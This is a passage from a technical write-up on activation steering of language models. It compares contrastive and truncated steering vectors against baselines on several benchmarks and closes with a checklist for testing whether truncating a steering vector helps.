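The unprojected vector scored 0.565 without the skew, so the nuisance reduced its score by 46%. The contrastive version lost only 12%, without access to topic labels. The last row, which excludes one direction, shows that exclusion works very well when the researcher knows which direction to exclude. The test suits the contrastive method because topic varies in every class and isn't part of any target concept. A confound that occurs only in the target's examples would be harder to remove, since the other classes would provide no evidence that it is separate from the target concept.

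The main comparison covers four benchmarks and three models. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. Scores run from 0 to 100 on every benchmark except AxBench.

| Method | AxBench | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Target's own top components | 0.53 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
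| Contrastive, k = 32 and r = 1 | 0.70 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive, tuned for each concept | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The baseline that uses the target's own top components comes closest to restricting the steering vector to the top components. It does slightly better than difference-in-means on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. The tuned contrastive method beats every other steering method in the study on all four benchmarks, although a written instruction works best on AxBench.

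The total AxBench gain over difference-in-means on Gemma is 0.36, and about half of it comes from the first two steps. Adding the projection to the displacement δ_t raised scores by 0.17 to 0.19 across the three models. The rest of the Gemma gain comes from measuring the target against the average of many concepts instead of a single neutral set.

Tuning also matters. Cross-validation chose k = 1 for 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts on Llama. With k = 1, the steering vector lies along the leading eigenvector of A, and the displacement determines only its sign.

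The contrastive method's lead also depends on how fluent the output must be. Averaged over the three models, the method raises the AxBench score by 404% over the unsteered model, compared with 198% for the next-best steering method. When only outputs rated at least 1.5 for both fluency and relevance count, the gains are 184% and 138%, measured on the 32 concepts where every method can meet that standard. At a threshold of 1.6, the gains are nearly equal, at 91% and 87%, but only 11 concepts remain.

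The method held up better than the others in long conversations. When Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with the contrastive vector and from 36% to 10% with difference-in-means.

### What to check before truncating

A researcher who wants to truncate a steering vector can test whether it helps with a few inexpensive checks.

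1. Check which matrix the components come from. The studies above use activations at the last token of a prompt, differences between two models, activations from a single task, and differences between scatter matrices. A direction can rank first in one of these and last in another. Components meant to describe normal activations should come from the same layer, token positions and kind of text as the steering, and the researcher should state whether the mean was subtracted.

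2. Look for outliers before choosing k. If massive activations dominate the spectrum, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, a rule such as "keep 90% of the variance" would keep only one nearly useless component. The researcher should therefore apply such a rule only after removing the unusually long activations.

3. Measure the effect at each rank on prompts that played no part in choosing the rank or the strength. Trying dozens of settings and reporting the best one overstates how well it works. Testing the discarded part of the vector by itself is also worthwhile, because if it steers as well as the part that was kept, the components don't separate signal from noise.

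4. Compare the top components with random subspaces of the same rank. Each projected vector should be rescaled to the same length, and several random subspaces are needed to show how much the results vary. If the top components do no better, their variance isn't the reason that truncation helped.

5. Compare fluency at strengths that change the behavior equally. Otherwise, a projection that merely weakens the vector will look like an improvement. Short answers can also hide the damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two settings that Chia and colleagues selected were equally coherent on single replies, but over 20 turns one scored 81 and the other 42.
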